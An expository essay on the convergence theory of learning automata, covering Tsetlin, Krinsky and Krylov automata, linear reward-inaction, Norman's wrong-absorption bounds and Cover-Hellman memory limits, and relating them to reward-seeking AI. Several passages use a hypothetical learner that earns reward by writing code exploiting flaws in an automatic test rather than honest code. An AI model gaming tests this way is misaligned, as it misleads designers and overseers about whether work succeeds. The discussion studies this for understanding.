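# Learning automata convergence theory and what it says about reward-seeking agents

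## What a learning automaton is and what it means for one to converge

A learning automaton repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and adjusts its probability of choosing each one based on the rewards it receives. It is one of the earliest models in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from reward, and it is simple enough that mathematicians can prove what it does in the long run. Some automata settle on the best action, some settle permanently on a worse one, and some never settle. Convergence theory describes which automata behave in each of these ways, and under what conditions.

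The first such models came from mathematical psychology, where Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used them in the 1950s to describe how animals and people learn. In Moscow, Mikhail Tsetlin and his colleagues studied how machines with a finite number of internal states behave in a random environment. Baba (1983), in *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications*, dates that idea to a 1961 paper by Tsetlin and credits Varshavskii and Vorontsova with showing in 1963 that automata with random transitions could learn too. American control engineers took up the subject later in the 1960s. The name "learning automaton" dates from Narendra and Thathachar's 1974 survey, *Learning Automata*.

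### The learner and its environment

Narendra and Thathachar introduce the problem with a student and an unreliable teacher. The student picks one of several answers and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong", but sometimes rejects the correct answer or accepts a mistaken one. The correct answer is the one the teacher calls "wrong" least often, so the student can find it only by answering the same question many times.

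The automaton takes the student's place, and a random environment takes the teacher's. On each trial the automaton picks one action at random, using its current action probabilities. The environment returns a 1 (reward) or a 0 (no reward, also called a penalty). Each action has its own reward probability, written d1, d2 and so on. These probabilities are not given to the automaton, and in the basic theory they never change. A fixed rule then uses the old action probabilities, the action and the response to compute the action probabilities for the next trial.

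Very little information passes round this loop. The automaton learns whether the action it took brought a reward, and nothing about what the others would have brought. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point to this as the main difference from supervised learning, where the learner sees the right answer. A basic automaton also builds no model of its environment and keeps no record of past trials. Everything it has learned sits in its present state, which may be one of a finite set of positions, as in Tsetlin's automaton, or simply the list of action probabilities. Two automata with the same state will behave alike from then on, however different their histories. (Some later designs also keep a running estimate of each action's reward probability, and the estimates then form part of the state.)

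Statisticians know the same problem as the multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The smallest interesting case has two actions. Let the first bring a reward with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, and write p for the automaton's current probability of choosing the first. Its average reward per trial is then

0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p.

An automaton that tosses a fair coin on every trial has p = 0.5 and receives an average of 0.7 rewards per trial. Always choosing the better action would yield 0.8, and always choosing the worse one 0.6. This difference of 0.2 is small enough that chance can easily hide it for a while. For example, if the automaton tries each action once, there is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that only the worse action is rewarded.

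### Expedient, optimal and ε-optimal

The coin-tossing automaton is the usual baseline. Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata* calls it the "pure chance automaton". A learner should at least do better than this. An automaton is *expedient* if its long-run expected reward is higher than that of random choice, which in the example means above 0.7.

An expedient automaton can still choose the worse action often. Under linear reward-penalty, one of the oldest update rules, the automaton moves probability toward an action after a reward and away from it by the same fraction after a penalty. Ünsal gives its long-run average penalty as the number of actions divided by the sum of 1/c over all actions, where c is an action's penalty probability. For two actions with penalty probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, this is 2/(5 + 2.5), or about 0.267, so the average reward is about 0.733. That makes the automaton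 expedient, but it still chooses the worse action in one trial in three on average, and running more trials doesn't reduce that share.

An automaton is *optimal* if its expected reward tends to that of the best action, here 0.8. It is *almost surely optimal* if p tends to 1 with probability one. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) call an almost surely optimal learner "infallible" and one with any positive chance of converging on the worse action "fallible". If every run settles on one action, optimal and almost surely optimal are equivalent, because the long-run expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2q, where q is the probability of settling on the worse action, and this equals 0.8 only when q is zero.

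Most of the classical theorems establish *ε-optimality*, which is stronger than expediency but weaker than optimality. An automaton is ε-optimal if, for any ε > 0, some setting of its parameters brings its long-run expected reward within ε of the best possible. The most important parameter is the learning step λ, the fraction by which one reward moves the action probabilities.

Narendra and Thathachar call an automaton *absolutely expedient* if its expected reward rises on every trial, whatever the reward probabilities and the current action probabilities, so long as no action probability is 0 or 1. Such an automaton may still fail to converge to the best action, because its expected reward can level off below the maximum. Several researchers overlooked this when they studied linear reward-inaction, the rule that moves probability toward an action after a reward and changes nothing after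 a penalty. Under this rule the expected value of p rises on every trial and cannot exceed 1, and they wrongly inferred that it must tend to 1. In the example it starts at 0.5 and levels off at 1 − q. The 1974 survey therefore downgraded the rule from optimal to ε-optimal.

### Settling for good and never settling

The difference between those two words comes from *absorbing states*, which are states the learner cannot leave. Under linear reward-inaction, the example has two, p = 1 and p = 0. At p = 0 the automaton never tries the first action, so it never receives the reward that would be needed to raise p. A learner that starts between the two states never reaches either in a finite number of trials, but Lamberton and colleagues show that it comes ever closer to one of them. For such a rule, "absorption" means this kind of convergence. *Wrong absorption* is convergence to the state in which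 the learner always chooses a worse action.

An *ergodic* scheme has no absorbing state, and its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started. Under linear reward-penalty, for example, p never comes to rest because each penalty pushes it back from whichever end it is approaching. Only the distribution of p converges. Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi (2022) note in *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* that absorbing schemes are usually used for environments that stay the same, and ergodic schemes for those that change. An automaton with an absorbing scheme can stop trying an action, and it then cannot discover that the action has improved.

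The same ε can therefore describe quite different outcomes. For example, a scheme's long-run expected reward might be 0.799, which is within 0.001 of the best. If the scheme is absorbing, one run in 200 ends up earning 0.6 forever while the other 199 earn 0.8. An ergodic scheme with the same average would spend about one trial in 200 on the worse action in every run. The difference may not matter to somebody who operates thousands of small automata, but it should matter a good deal to somebody who plans to train one learner and then rely on it.

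### The tolerance comes before the step

In ε-optimality, one first fixes a tolerance and then chooses a learning step small enough to meet it. No single step, however small, meets every tolerance.

For linear reward-inaction, Lamberton and colleagues prove both parts of this. With p starting at 0.5 in the 0.8/0.6 example, they bound the probability of wrong absorption by 8λ/(1 − λ)², which is about 8 per cent for a step λ of 0.01, about 0.8 per cent for a step of 0.001, and approaches zero as the step does. To get within 0.001 of the best expected reward, the probability of wrong absorption must be at most 0.5 per cent, and by this bound a step of 0.0006 is small enough.

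The paper's lower bound shows that the probability of failure never reaches zero. In the same example, the probability is at least 0.5 raised to the power 1/(0.6λ), which is roughly one in 100,000 for a step of 0.1 and less than one in 10^50 for a step of 0.01. The two bounds are enormously far apart, so they give little indication of how often a given automaton will fail. The paper leaves open whether either bound could be tighter.

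Small steps also slow convergence. In *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models*, Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang (2015) ran linear reward-inaction with a step of 0.015. A typical run took about 500 trials to converge with two actions and about 2,000 with ten. With a larger step, the automaton converges faster but is more likely to converge to a wrong action.

Martin and Tilak (2011) point out in *On epsilon-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* that researchers do not agree on what ε-optimal means. One common version has two tolerances, ε for how close p must come to 1 and δ for how often it may fail to. For every ε and δ there must be a time T and a step λ₀ such that, on every trial after T and for every step below λ₀, p exceeds 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. No automaton of this sort can satisfy the definition as literally stated,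 because once T is fixed, one can pick a step so small that p has hardly moved by trial T + 1. The waiting time has to depend on the step as well, and Martin and Tilak avoid the problem by letting the step shrink as the trials go on.

Another definition of ε-optimality requires that, for every ε > 0, some fixed step size keeps p above 1 − ε from some trial onward, with probability one. Linear reward-inaction doesn't meet this definition, because at any fixed step size it has some chance of converging to p = 0. It does meet Narendra and Thathachar's definition, which depends only on the expected reward. A learner described as ε-optimal may therefore still have a small chance of permanent failure, depending on which definition the paper uses.

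### Driven by reward, maximising reward, seeking reward

People often say that a system trained by reward "maximises reward", which can mean at least three things. The weakest is that reward changes the system during learning. Every learning automaton is *reward-driven* in this sense by construction. A stronger claim is that the system's behaviour comes to earn as much reward as the environment offers. The convergence theorems address this claim, which can be false of a reward-driven learner, as when it locks onto an inferior action (wrong absorption). The strongest claim is that the system is *reward-seeking*, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

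Linear reward-inaction is a clear case of the second without the third. Suppose the automaton has learned to choose the first action with probability p = 0.999999, and that action then stops bringing any reward. Penalties don't change p under this rule, so the automaton will choose the first action about a million more times, on average, before it tries the second action. An agent that acted for the sake of reward, and knew of the change, would switch at once. The automaton has no expectation of reward to revise, because in the two-action case its entire state is the number p.

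The distinction matters more for more complex learners, whose internal workings are harder to interpret. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward can shape an agent without becoming the agent's goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. An automaton could meet this criterion, because the criterion concerns only the agent's choices. If an automaton is offered exactly those two options for long enough, it will very probably learn to take the reward, even though it has no concept of reward. Distinguishing an agent that seeks reward from one that repeats what it was rewarded for therefore requires a choice the agent has not been trained on.

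*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a narrower definition, in which a classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the current run of a task. Good performance in training does not show that a system is like this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several rival accounts of what might drive a trained AI, including the pursuit of reward, a patchwork of learned habits and a nearly arbitrary long-term goal, and notes that all are compatible with highly rewarded behaviour. Which account fits large trained systems is still in dispute.

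The reward can also differ from what the designer wanted. Every term defined so far, from expedient to almost surely optimal, measures success by the signal the learner receives. That signal is usually a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Suppose a learner is rewarded when a computer program passes an automatic test. Its first action writes code that exploits flaws in the test and passes 80 per cent of the time, and its second writes honest code that passes 60 per cent of the time. Choosing the first action is *reward hacking*, which means earning the proxy reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. An almost surely optimal automaton will converge on that action with probability one. An automaton capable of wrong absorption could instead converge on the honest code, which would serve the designer better.

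## The first models: probability matching and Tsetlin's finite automata, 1950s and 1960s

In the psychological models of the 1950s, the learner was typically a rat in a maze or a person guessing which of two lights would come on next. Bush and Mosteller described the learner by its probability p of making the first response. The outcome of each trial moved p a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 or 0. Estes and Suppes, in *Foundations of Linear Models*, reduce the version with a single learning step λ to three axioms. If the outcome reinforces the first response, p becomes (1 − λ)p + λ. If it reinforces the second, p becomes (1 − λ)p. If it reinforces neither, p does not change. An outcome can reinforce a response the learner did not make. For example, when the left light comes on, it strengthens the tendency to guess "left" even if the person guessed "right".

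Suppose the left light comes on in 70% of trials, whatever the person guesses. The average value of p after the next trial is then

(1 − λ)p + 0.7λ,

which equals p only when p is 0.7. The learner ends up guessing "left" about 70% of the time, whatever its learning step and wherever it started. This is *probability matching*. It is a poor way to guess, because the matching learner is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, and somebody who always said "left" would be right in 70%. A smaller learning step makes p fluctuate less around 0.7 but does not move the average.

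The outcome can also depend on the response. Let a be the chance that a trial reinforces the first response after the learner makes it, and b the chance that it reinforces the first response after the learner makes the second. Estes and Suppes show that, if every trial reinforces one response or the other, the long-run share of first responses is b/(1 − a + b). In a guessing experiment they report, with a = 0.66 and b = 1, the formula gives about 0.75, and the subjects' choices in the last block of trials were close to that. Because b = 1, choosing the second response was never reinforced, yet the subjects still chose it about a quarter of the time. Dropping it would have raised their success rate from about 49% to 66%.

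The same formula covers a learning automaton for which a reward reinforces the action just taken and a penalty reinforces the other one. Then a is d1 and b is c2, where c = 1 − d is an action's penalty probability, and the better action's share is c2/(c1 + c2). With reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 this is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, the figure already given for linear reward-penalty. (If a penalty reinforces neither action, the rule is linear reward-inaction.)

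Estes and Suppes also calculated what would happen if the learner remembered a little more. Suppose that after each trial it reinforces whichever light has come on more often in the last three trials. If the left light comes on in 70% of trials, the majority favours "left" with probability 0.7²(3 − 2 × 0.7), or 0.784, and p settles at that value. As the learner's memory gets longer, this value tends to 1, and p approaches it at the same rate as before. This was a calculation, not an experiment, but it suggests that matching comes from reacting to one outcome at a time, and that a learner with some memory could do better.

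### Tsetlin's automaton

Beginning with *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961), Tsetlin put the memory into the learner's internal state. The Tsetlin automaton has N states for each of two actions, at depths 0 to N − 1, and it takes the action its current state belongs to. A reward moves it one step deeper, or leaves it in place if it is already at the deepest state. A penalty moves it one step outward, or, if it is at depth 0, switches it to depth 0 of the other action.

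The rule is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the environment. The automaton's depth is a crude record of how well the current action has been doing. With N = 1, it repeats an action after a reward and switches after a penalty. With N = 5, it needs five more penalties than rewards to abandon an action from the deepest position, and a reward received there does not move it any deeper.

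The long-run behaviour follows from one observation. The states form a line, with the two edges meeting in the middle, so the automaton can cross any point on the line only by stepping from one neighbour to the other. Over a long run it must cross each point equally often in both directions. Take two neighbouring depths of the first action, k and k + 1, and write s(k) for the share of trials spent at depth k. Inward crossings happen at rate s(k)d1 and outward ones at rate s(k + 1)c1. Setting these equal gives

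s(k + 1) = (d1/c1) s(k),

so each further step inward multiplies the share by d1/c1. The same holds for the second action with d2/c2. At the border the automaton crosses only on penalties, so the two edge states have shares in the ratio c2 to c1. Adding up the states on each side gives the odds of the first action over the second:

(c2/c1) × [1 + (d1/c1) + … + (d1/c1)^(N−1)] / [1 + (d2/c2) + … + (d2/c2)^(N−1)].

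In the 0.8/0.6 example, d1/c1 is 4 and d2/c2 is 1.5. With N = 1, both sums equal 1 and the odds are 2, so the automaton takes the better action 67% of the time, no better than the matching learner. With N = 5, the sums are 341 and about 13.2, the odds are about 52 to 1, and the automaton takes the better action 98% of the time. With N = 10, it does so 99.98% of the time. Some finite N is enough for any tolerance, so the automaton is ε-optimal in this environment, with more memory serving the same purpose as a smaller learning step.

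The automaton still switches between the two actions forever. An average visit to the better action lasts (1/c1) times the first sum, or 1,705 trials for N = 5, and an average visit to the worse action lasts about 33 trials.

Memory also makes the automaton slow to respond to a change. If it is at the deepest position of the better action when the two reward probabilities swap, its first switch takes 74 trials on average when N is 5, about 800 when N is 10, and about 50,000 when N is 20.

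### When rewards are scarce, and when they are plentiful

Now lower both reward probabilities by 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking is the same and so is the gap. But d1/c1 is now 2/3 and d2/c2 is 1/4, and since both are below 1, deeper states are less and less likely. However large N becomes, the first sum cannot exceed 3 and the second cannot exceed 4/3. In general, when both penalty probabilities are above one half, the odds tend to

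(2c2 − 1)/(2c1 − 1)

as N grows. Here that is 0.6/0.2 = 3. An automaton with unlimited memory would therefore take the better action only 75% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.35, against 0.4 for the best action and 0.3 for a coin toss. With N = 5 it already reaches 72%, so nearly all of the memory beyond that is wasted.

Oommen (2020), in *A Summary of Some Topics*, gives the condition for ε-optimality: the smaller of the two penalty probabilities must be at most one half, which means the better action must bring a reward at least half the time. Otherwise penalties outnumber rewards on both actions, and the automaton keeps drifting back to the border even when it has chosen the better one.

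The guarantee depends on the absolute level of reward as well as on which action earns more, and this matters for anybody who specifies a reward. If a designer makes a test stricter, so that every way of attempting it passes 40 percentage points less often, the best attempt is still the best, and an agent that compared expected rewards would choose as before. Tsetlin's automaton does not compare them. It responds to the balance of rewards and penalties on the action it is taking, and the stricter test tips that balance against both actions.

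Mackie (1980) found in *Theory and application of learning automata* that too much reward causes a different problem. Mackie built the automaton from digital electronics, with 2,048 states per action, and tested it in an environment that swapped the two actions' reward probabilities at regular intervals. With probabilities of 15/16 and 1/16, the automaton worked well and began to move toward the other action as soon as they were swapped. With 1/4 and 1/16, it hovered around the border between the two actions and kept switching. With 15/16 and 13/16, it stayed with one action regardless of the swaps.

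The formula for the odds does not show that last result because it describes only long-run behavior. In the long run, an automaton with so much memory will spend almost all its time on the better of two well-rewarded actions. But if it starts in the deepest position of an action with a reward probability of 13/16, it will take more than 10^1,300 trials on average to switch for the first time.

In the 0.8/0.6 example, an automaton with unlimited memory that starts at the edge of an action picked by a coin toss would lock into the worse action in a quarter of all runs. Each visit to the better action has a 3/4 chance of never ending, and each visit to the worse one has a 1/3 chance. The order of the two limits therefore matters, as it did with the learning step. With memory size N held fixed, the automaton's choices settle into long-run shares, and a large enough N brings the better action's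 share as near to 100% as desired. But if the number of trials is fixed first, an automaton with a large enough N drifts into one action early, and one time in four it is the wrong one. Tsetlin's automaton is ergodic for every finite N, so it would eventually leave the worse action, but with a large N the user could not tell a long stay there from permanent absorption.

### Krinsky and Krylov

Two Soviet designs of 1963 removed the condition on the reward level, and Oommen lists both as ε-optimal in all stationary environments. V. I. Krinsky's automaton treats penalties as Tsetlin's does, but any reward sends it straight to the deepest position. To leave an action from there it needs N penalties in a row. An average visit to an action then lasts (1/c)^N trials, and the odds become simply

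(c2/c1)^N.

The odds of choosing the better action grow without limit as N increases whenever c2 is larger than c1, however large both are. In the 0.4/0.2 environment the odds are (4/3)^N, so the automaton chooses the better action on 81% of trials with N = 5 and 95% with N = 10.

V. Yu. Krylov's automaton differs from Tsetlin's in its response to penalties. Both move deeper after a reward, but after a penalty Krylov's moves outward or deeper with equal probability, so half of all penalties have the effect of rewards. As Mackie points out, a Krylov automaton facing a penalty probability of c moves exactly as a Tsetlin automaton would if the penalty probability were c/2. Since c/2 can never exceed one half, the condition that the penalty probability not exceed one half always holds. Thathachar and Oommen (1983) derive the general relationship between the two environments in *On the Essential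 Equivalence of Two Families of Learning Automata*, so Krylov's randomised automaton can be studied through Tsetlin's simpler one.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. A designer stuck with a Tsetlin automaton in a harsh environment could leave the learner unchanged and convert half of the penalties, chosen at random, into rewards. In the example, reward probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 would become 0.7 and 0.6. This halves the gap between the actions, because the worse action has more penalties to convert, but the learner chooses the better action more often, 98% of the time instead of 75% when N = 10.

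The drawback is that a Krylov automaton always operates in the plentiful-reward regime in which Mackie's Tsetlin automaton had stuck. Mackie also built a Krylov automaton, with 2,045 states per action, and ran it with penalty probabilities of 0 and 15/16. When the environment swapped the two, the automaton kept choosing an action that now brought a penalty 15 times in 16. Halving turns 15/16 into 15/32, just under one half, and with that many states the slight inward drift keeps the automaton on that action for more than 10^110 trials on average. Mackie found very long switching times even at modest memory sizes. Krylov seems to have removed the condition from the theorem but left much of the practical difficulty in place.

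Designers still adjust the strength of penalties in this way. A Tsetlin machine is a pattern-recognition system in which many small automata of this type each decide whether to include a condition in a rule. In *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, Granmo (2022) works through an example with one four-state automaton. The condition holds for 10% of the examples in the target class and 10% of those outside it, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If the automaton acts on every observation that counts against the condition, it includes the condition 4% of the time. If it acts on only one in fifteen of those observations, it includes the condition 87% of the time. Granmo presents this setting as a useful control because it lets a rule pick up rarer patterns, but it also means that the designer's choice changes what the automaton learns from the same data.

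### The limit for any finite memory

The 75% ceiling is specific to Tsetlin's design. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) asked how well any machine with m states could do if its rule is fixed over time and may use random numbers. Their learner knows the two reward probabilities but not which action has which.

What limits it is how much a single response can reveal. In the 0.8/0.6 example, a reward is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as likely from the better action as from the worse, and a penalty is 0.4/0.2 = 2 times as likely from the worse as from the better. Let L be the larger of the two ratios, here 2. When the two hypotheses about which action is better are equally likely beforehand, the largest possible share for the better action is

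L^(m−1) / (L^(m−1) + 1).

The proof compares how often the machine occupies each state under the two hypotheses. Changing the hypothesis can make any particular move at most L times as frequent or L times rarer. The proof orders the states by how strongly they favour the first hypothesis. Between neighbouring states, inward moves can become up to L times as frequent and outward moves up to L times rarer, so the ratio of occupancies under the two hypotheses can grow by a factor of at most L². *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970), a companion paper about testing hypotheses with m states, supplies the lemma for this step. Over m − 1 steps, the ratio can grow by a factor of at most L^(2(m−1)). The machine has to do well under both hypotheses, and if it does equally well under each, its odds of taking the better action are at most the square root of this bound, L^(m−1).

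A Tsetlin automaton has m = 2N states. With N = 1 in the 0.8/0.6 example it reaches the limit exactly, since both give two thirds. With more memory it falls behind, and in the harsh environment, where L is also 2, it falls a long way behind:

| Long-run share of the better action | 0.8/0.6, N = 5 | 0.4/0.2, N = 5 | 0.4/0.2, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin | 98.1% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Krinsky | 97.0% | 80.8% | 94.7% |
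| Krylov | 97.7% | 83.8% | 97.7% |
| Limit for any machine with 2N states | 99.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Cover and Hellman also give a design that comes as close to the limit as desired. Its m states again form a line, but it moves only on the more informative kind of response and ignores the other. In the states between the two ends, it picks an action by tossing a fair coin. At each end, it almost always takes the action that the evidence favours, but tries the other with a small probability δ. As δ shrinks, the machine waits longer between moves and spends nearly all its time at the ends, and its performance approaches the limit without reaching it. Setting δ = 0 gives far worse results, because the machine then stops exploring at the ends and can no longer correct a mistake.

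To build this machine, the designer only needs to know whether the reward probabilities add up to more or less than 1, not their exact values. If the sum is more than 1, as with 0.8 and 0.6, penalties are the informative events and the machine should ignore rewards. If it is less, the machine should ignore penalties. So the design of even the best finite-memory learner depends on the general level of reward.

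The limit is severe when the actions have nearly equal reward probabilities. For probabilities of 0.501 and 0.5, L is about 1.002, and Cover and Hellman calculate that no machine with 500 states can choose the better action more than about 73% of the time.

The limit assumes a rule that never changes. Cover had already shown in 1968 that four states are enough for the share to reach 100% if the rule may depend on the trial number, although the learner must then keep a count of trials that can grow without bound. The limit also doesn't apply to a learner whose action probability can take any value between 0 and 1, because that learner has infinitely many possible states. Narendra and Thathachar credit Varshavskii and Vorontsova with observing that an automaton that updates its action probabilities can use fewer internal states than a deterministic one. Most of the later theory concerns automata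 that update their action probabilities.

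## Reward without penalty: how a learner locks onto one action, 1968 to the 1970s

In the psychological models that led to probability matching, almost every outcome reinforced one response or the other. Some psychologists instead assumed that a trial without reward has no effect. *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (Norman, 1968) relates the two assumptions to two kinds of animal experiment. In one kind, an animal that finds no food on one side may correct itself and collect the food on the other. If a corrected response counts as much as an original one, the model predicts matching. In the other kind, the trial ends with the error, and animals consistently came to choose the better side on a very high proportion of trials.

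The second kind of experiment suggests a simple rule for two actions. If the first action brings a reward, p becomes p + λ(1 − p). If the second brings a reward, p becomes (1 − λ)p. After a trial without reward, p does not change. Bush and Mosteller had described this rule in their 1955 book, and engineers later named it linear reward-inaction, or L_R-I.

### A steady pull toward the better action

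The first action brings a reward on a given trial with probability d1p, and the second does so with probability d2(1 − p). The expected change in p is therefore

d1p × λ(1 − p) − d2(1 − p) × λp = λ(d1 − d2)p(1 − p).

This is positive whenever the first action is better and p is strictly between 0 and 1. It equals 0.05λ when the reward probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and p is 0.5. It is zero at the two absorbing states, p = 0 and p = 1.

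In every run, p converges to either 0 or 1. Because p rises on average and cannot exceed 1, the martingale convergence theorem guarantees that it converges to some value. That value cannot lie between 0 and 1, because both actions would then keep bringing rewards, and each reward would move p by λ(1 − p) or λp, neither of which would shrink to zero.

Norman also proved that the automaton switches between the two actions only a finite number of times. It eventually takes the same action forever, even though the probability of the other never reaches zero. Suppose λ is 0.1 and p has fallen to 0.01. While the automaton keeps taking the worse action, p shrinks by an average of 6% per trial, so the chances of trying the better one add up to only 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, over the rest of the run. The automaton will therefore probably never try the better action again and get the evidence that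 would correct it.

### Why a favourable average is not enough

Lamberton and colleagues point out that if p moved by exactly its expected change on every trial, it would climb to 1 from any starting point above zero. The automaton's actual jumps are much larger than this average. At p = 0.5 in the example, the standard deviation of a single change is about 0.42λ, more than eight times the expected change of 0.05λ.

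The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the random spread grows only with its square root, so the gain matches the spread after about 70 trials. The outcome depends on how far p has moved by then. With a step of 0.01, p has typically moved by a few hundredths, and the automaton still tries both actions often. With a step of 0.5, two or three early rewards have probably already determined which action it locks onto.

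In the latter case, the worse action can receive every reward. Its first reward takes p from 0.5 to 0.25, the next to 0.125, and so on. The chance that the next reward comes from the worse action is 43% at the start, then 69%, then 84%, and continues to rise toward 100%. Multiplying these chances together gives about a 21% chance that the worse action receives every reward in a run.

Lamberton and colleagues give an identity that shows how p can rise on average even though some runs lock onto the worse action. The probability of ending on the better action equals the starting value of p plus the sum of the expected changes over all trials. Each expected change is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), which tends to zero as runs settle at either 0 or 1. A run stuck at 0 adds nothing more to the sum, so the total can stay below 1. The rising average therefore guarantees only that the probability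 of ending on the better action is higher than the starting value of p.

### How often it fails

Let h(p) be the probability of wrong absorption from a starting point p. After one trial the automaton is in one of three places, and h(p) must equal the average of the probabilities from those places:

h(p) = d1p h(p + λ(1 − p)) + d2(1 − p) h((1 − λ)p) + [1 − d1p − d2(1 − p)] h(p),

with h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 0. Mosteller and Tatsuoka (1960), in *Ultimate Choice between two Attractive Goals*, had used an equation of this kind to predict what fraction of a population would end up preferring each choice, and had found good approximations to its solution. Norman proved that the equation has exactly one continuous solution, but simple formulas for it exist in very few cases. Nobody had yet proved that wrong absorption becomes rare when the learning step is small, and Norman's work began as an attempt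 to do so.

The proof replaces the unknown function with one that is easy to follow, f(p) = e^(−xp/λ), where x is a positive number to be chosen. A reward for the first action multiplies f by e^(−x(1 − p)), and a reward for the second multiplies it by e^(xp). The step has cancelled out of both factors, so one value of x will serve for every step. On average f falls or stays level if

d2(1 − p)(e^(xp) − 1) ≤ d1p(1 − e^(−x(1 − p))).

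Norman shows that this condition holds for every p if it holds in the limit as p approaches 1. In that limit, it reduces to (e^x − 1)/x ≤ d1/d2. In the example, d1/d2 is 4/3, so the largest x that satisfies the inequality is about 0.550.

A quantity that never rises on average cannot finish higher, on average, than it started. In runs that end on the worse action f finishes at 1, and in the others it finishes at e^(−x/λ). Therefore

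h(p) + [1 − h(p)]e^(−x/λ) ≤ e^(−xp/λ),

which puts a ceiling on h(p). A floor comes from the opposite requirement, that f never falls on average. The critical case is then p near 0, the condition is (1 − e^(−x))/x ≤ d2/d1 = 3/4, and x is about 0.606. (This is the same function as before, since (e^x − 1)/x equals 3/4 at x = −0.606.) For a run that starts at p = 0.5, the two bounds simplify to

1/(1 + e^(0.303/λ)) ≤ h ≤ 1/(1 + e^(0.275/λ)).

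The table gives their values, with two measures of speed. The number of switches comes from another of Norman's formulas, which relates it to the probability of wrong absorption. The last column gives the number of trials the averaged version of the rule needs to move p from 0.5 to 0.99, about 23/λ.

| Learning step λ | Wrong absorption, lower bound | Wrong absorption, upper bound | Average number of switches between actions | Trials from 0.5 to 0.99, averaged rule |
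|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.3% | 36.6% | 2 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 18.0% | 20.2% | 13 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 42 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.23% | 0.41% | 96 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10^−14 | 1.1 × 10^−12 | 497 | 2,300 |

Halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the learning time and cuts the risk of locking onto the wrong action by a factor of at least eleven. Norman's bounds are far tighter than those Lamberton and colleagues published 36 years later. To keep the risk below 0.5%, Norman's bounds allow a step of 0.05, while the later bounds require one of about 0.0006. The automaton can therefore learn about 80 times faster with the step Norman's bounds allow.

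The risk of locking onto the worse action depends as much on the better action's starting probability, p, as on the step size, λ. Unless p is close to 1, the risk is roughly e^(−0.55p/λ) or a little less, so a smaller p requires a proportionally smaller step to keep the risk about the same. With a step of 0.1, a better action that starts with a probability of 0.1 loses to the worse one in 54% to 58% of runs. Reducing that risk to between 0.2% and 0.4% requires a step of 0.01, while an automaton that starts with equal probabilities achieves the same risk with a step of 0.05.

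Norman suggested that the shape of the solution "may help to explain" a small discrepancy in a 1965 experiment. Weinstock and colleagues had found that a few more real rats than simulated ones settled on the worse side. The simulated rats in the relevant group had all started at p = 0.5, whereas the real ones presumably had varied initial preferences. The curve of h against p bends upward, so a rat that starts out leaning toward the worse side raises the average risk by more than a rat leaning equally far the other way lowers it. With a step of 0.1 in the 0.8/0.6 example, about 9% to 10% of a group that starts half at 0.3 and half at 0.7 would settle on the worse side, nearly twice the rate for a group that all starts at 0.5.

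The figures in the table also depend on a fairly wide gap between the actions. Norman (1971), in *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, studied what happens when the gap is about as small as the learning step. The path of p then resembles a continuous random motion, a diffusion, and the probability of wrong absorption from p = 0.5 is approximately

1/(1 + e^(g/λ)),

where g is the gap divided by the reward probability itself. For reward probabilities of 0.501 and 0.5, g is 0.002. A step of 0.01, which hardly ever failed in the 0.8/0.6 example, now leads to the worse action in about 45% of runs, and cutting that to 1% would take a step of about 0.0004. A designer who doesn't know the gap cannot say in advance which step is safe. Measured in reward, such a mistake is cheap, since it costs only one reward in a thousand trials. It can still be serious if the reward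 is a proxy and the two actions differ greatly in ways it does not measure.

### Equal rewards and the ratio result

When d1 = d2, the expected change in p is zero at every point, so the average of p across runs stays at its starting value. Since every run ends at 0 or 1, the share that ends at 1 must equal that value. The automaton still locks onto one action for good, and each action's chance of being that one is its starting probability. Norman proves this result, which holds for any learning step.

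When both actions have the same reward probability d, a smaller step size λ does not change the automaton's chance of locking onto either action, but it delays the lock-in. The average of p(1 − p), which is largest when the automaton is undecided, is multiplied by 1 − λ²d on each trial. With d = 0.7, it halves about every 100 trials for a step of 0.1 and every 9,900 trials for a step of 0.01. The delay grows with 1/λ² when the reward probabilities are equal, but only with 1/λ when they differ.

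Suppose an automaton can pass an automatic test either by writing honest code or by exploiting a flaw in the test, and each method works 70% of the time. If it starts out choosing between them evenly, it will settle on the exploit in half of all runs, and if it starts by choosing the exploit 1% of the time, it will do so in 1% of runs. The reward doesn't favour either action, but without it the automaton would have kept its original probabilities. An observer who saw only one finished run might easily infer that the reward favoured the action the automaton settled on. Language models trained by reward can similarly lose variety among equally rewarded answers.

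Norman's version of the rule also allows a different step for each action, which might apply if one action's reward were larger or came sooner. The lottery then occurs when the step multiplied by the reward probability is the same for both actions. For example, if the reward probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, steps of 0.09 and 0.12 give a product of 0.072 for each action. If the first step stayed at 0.09 and the second were larger than 0.12, the automaton would favour the second action, even though it brings rewards less often.

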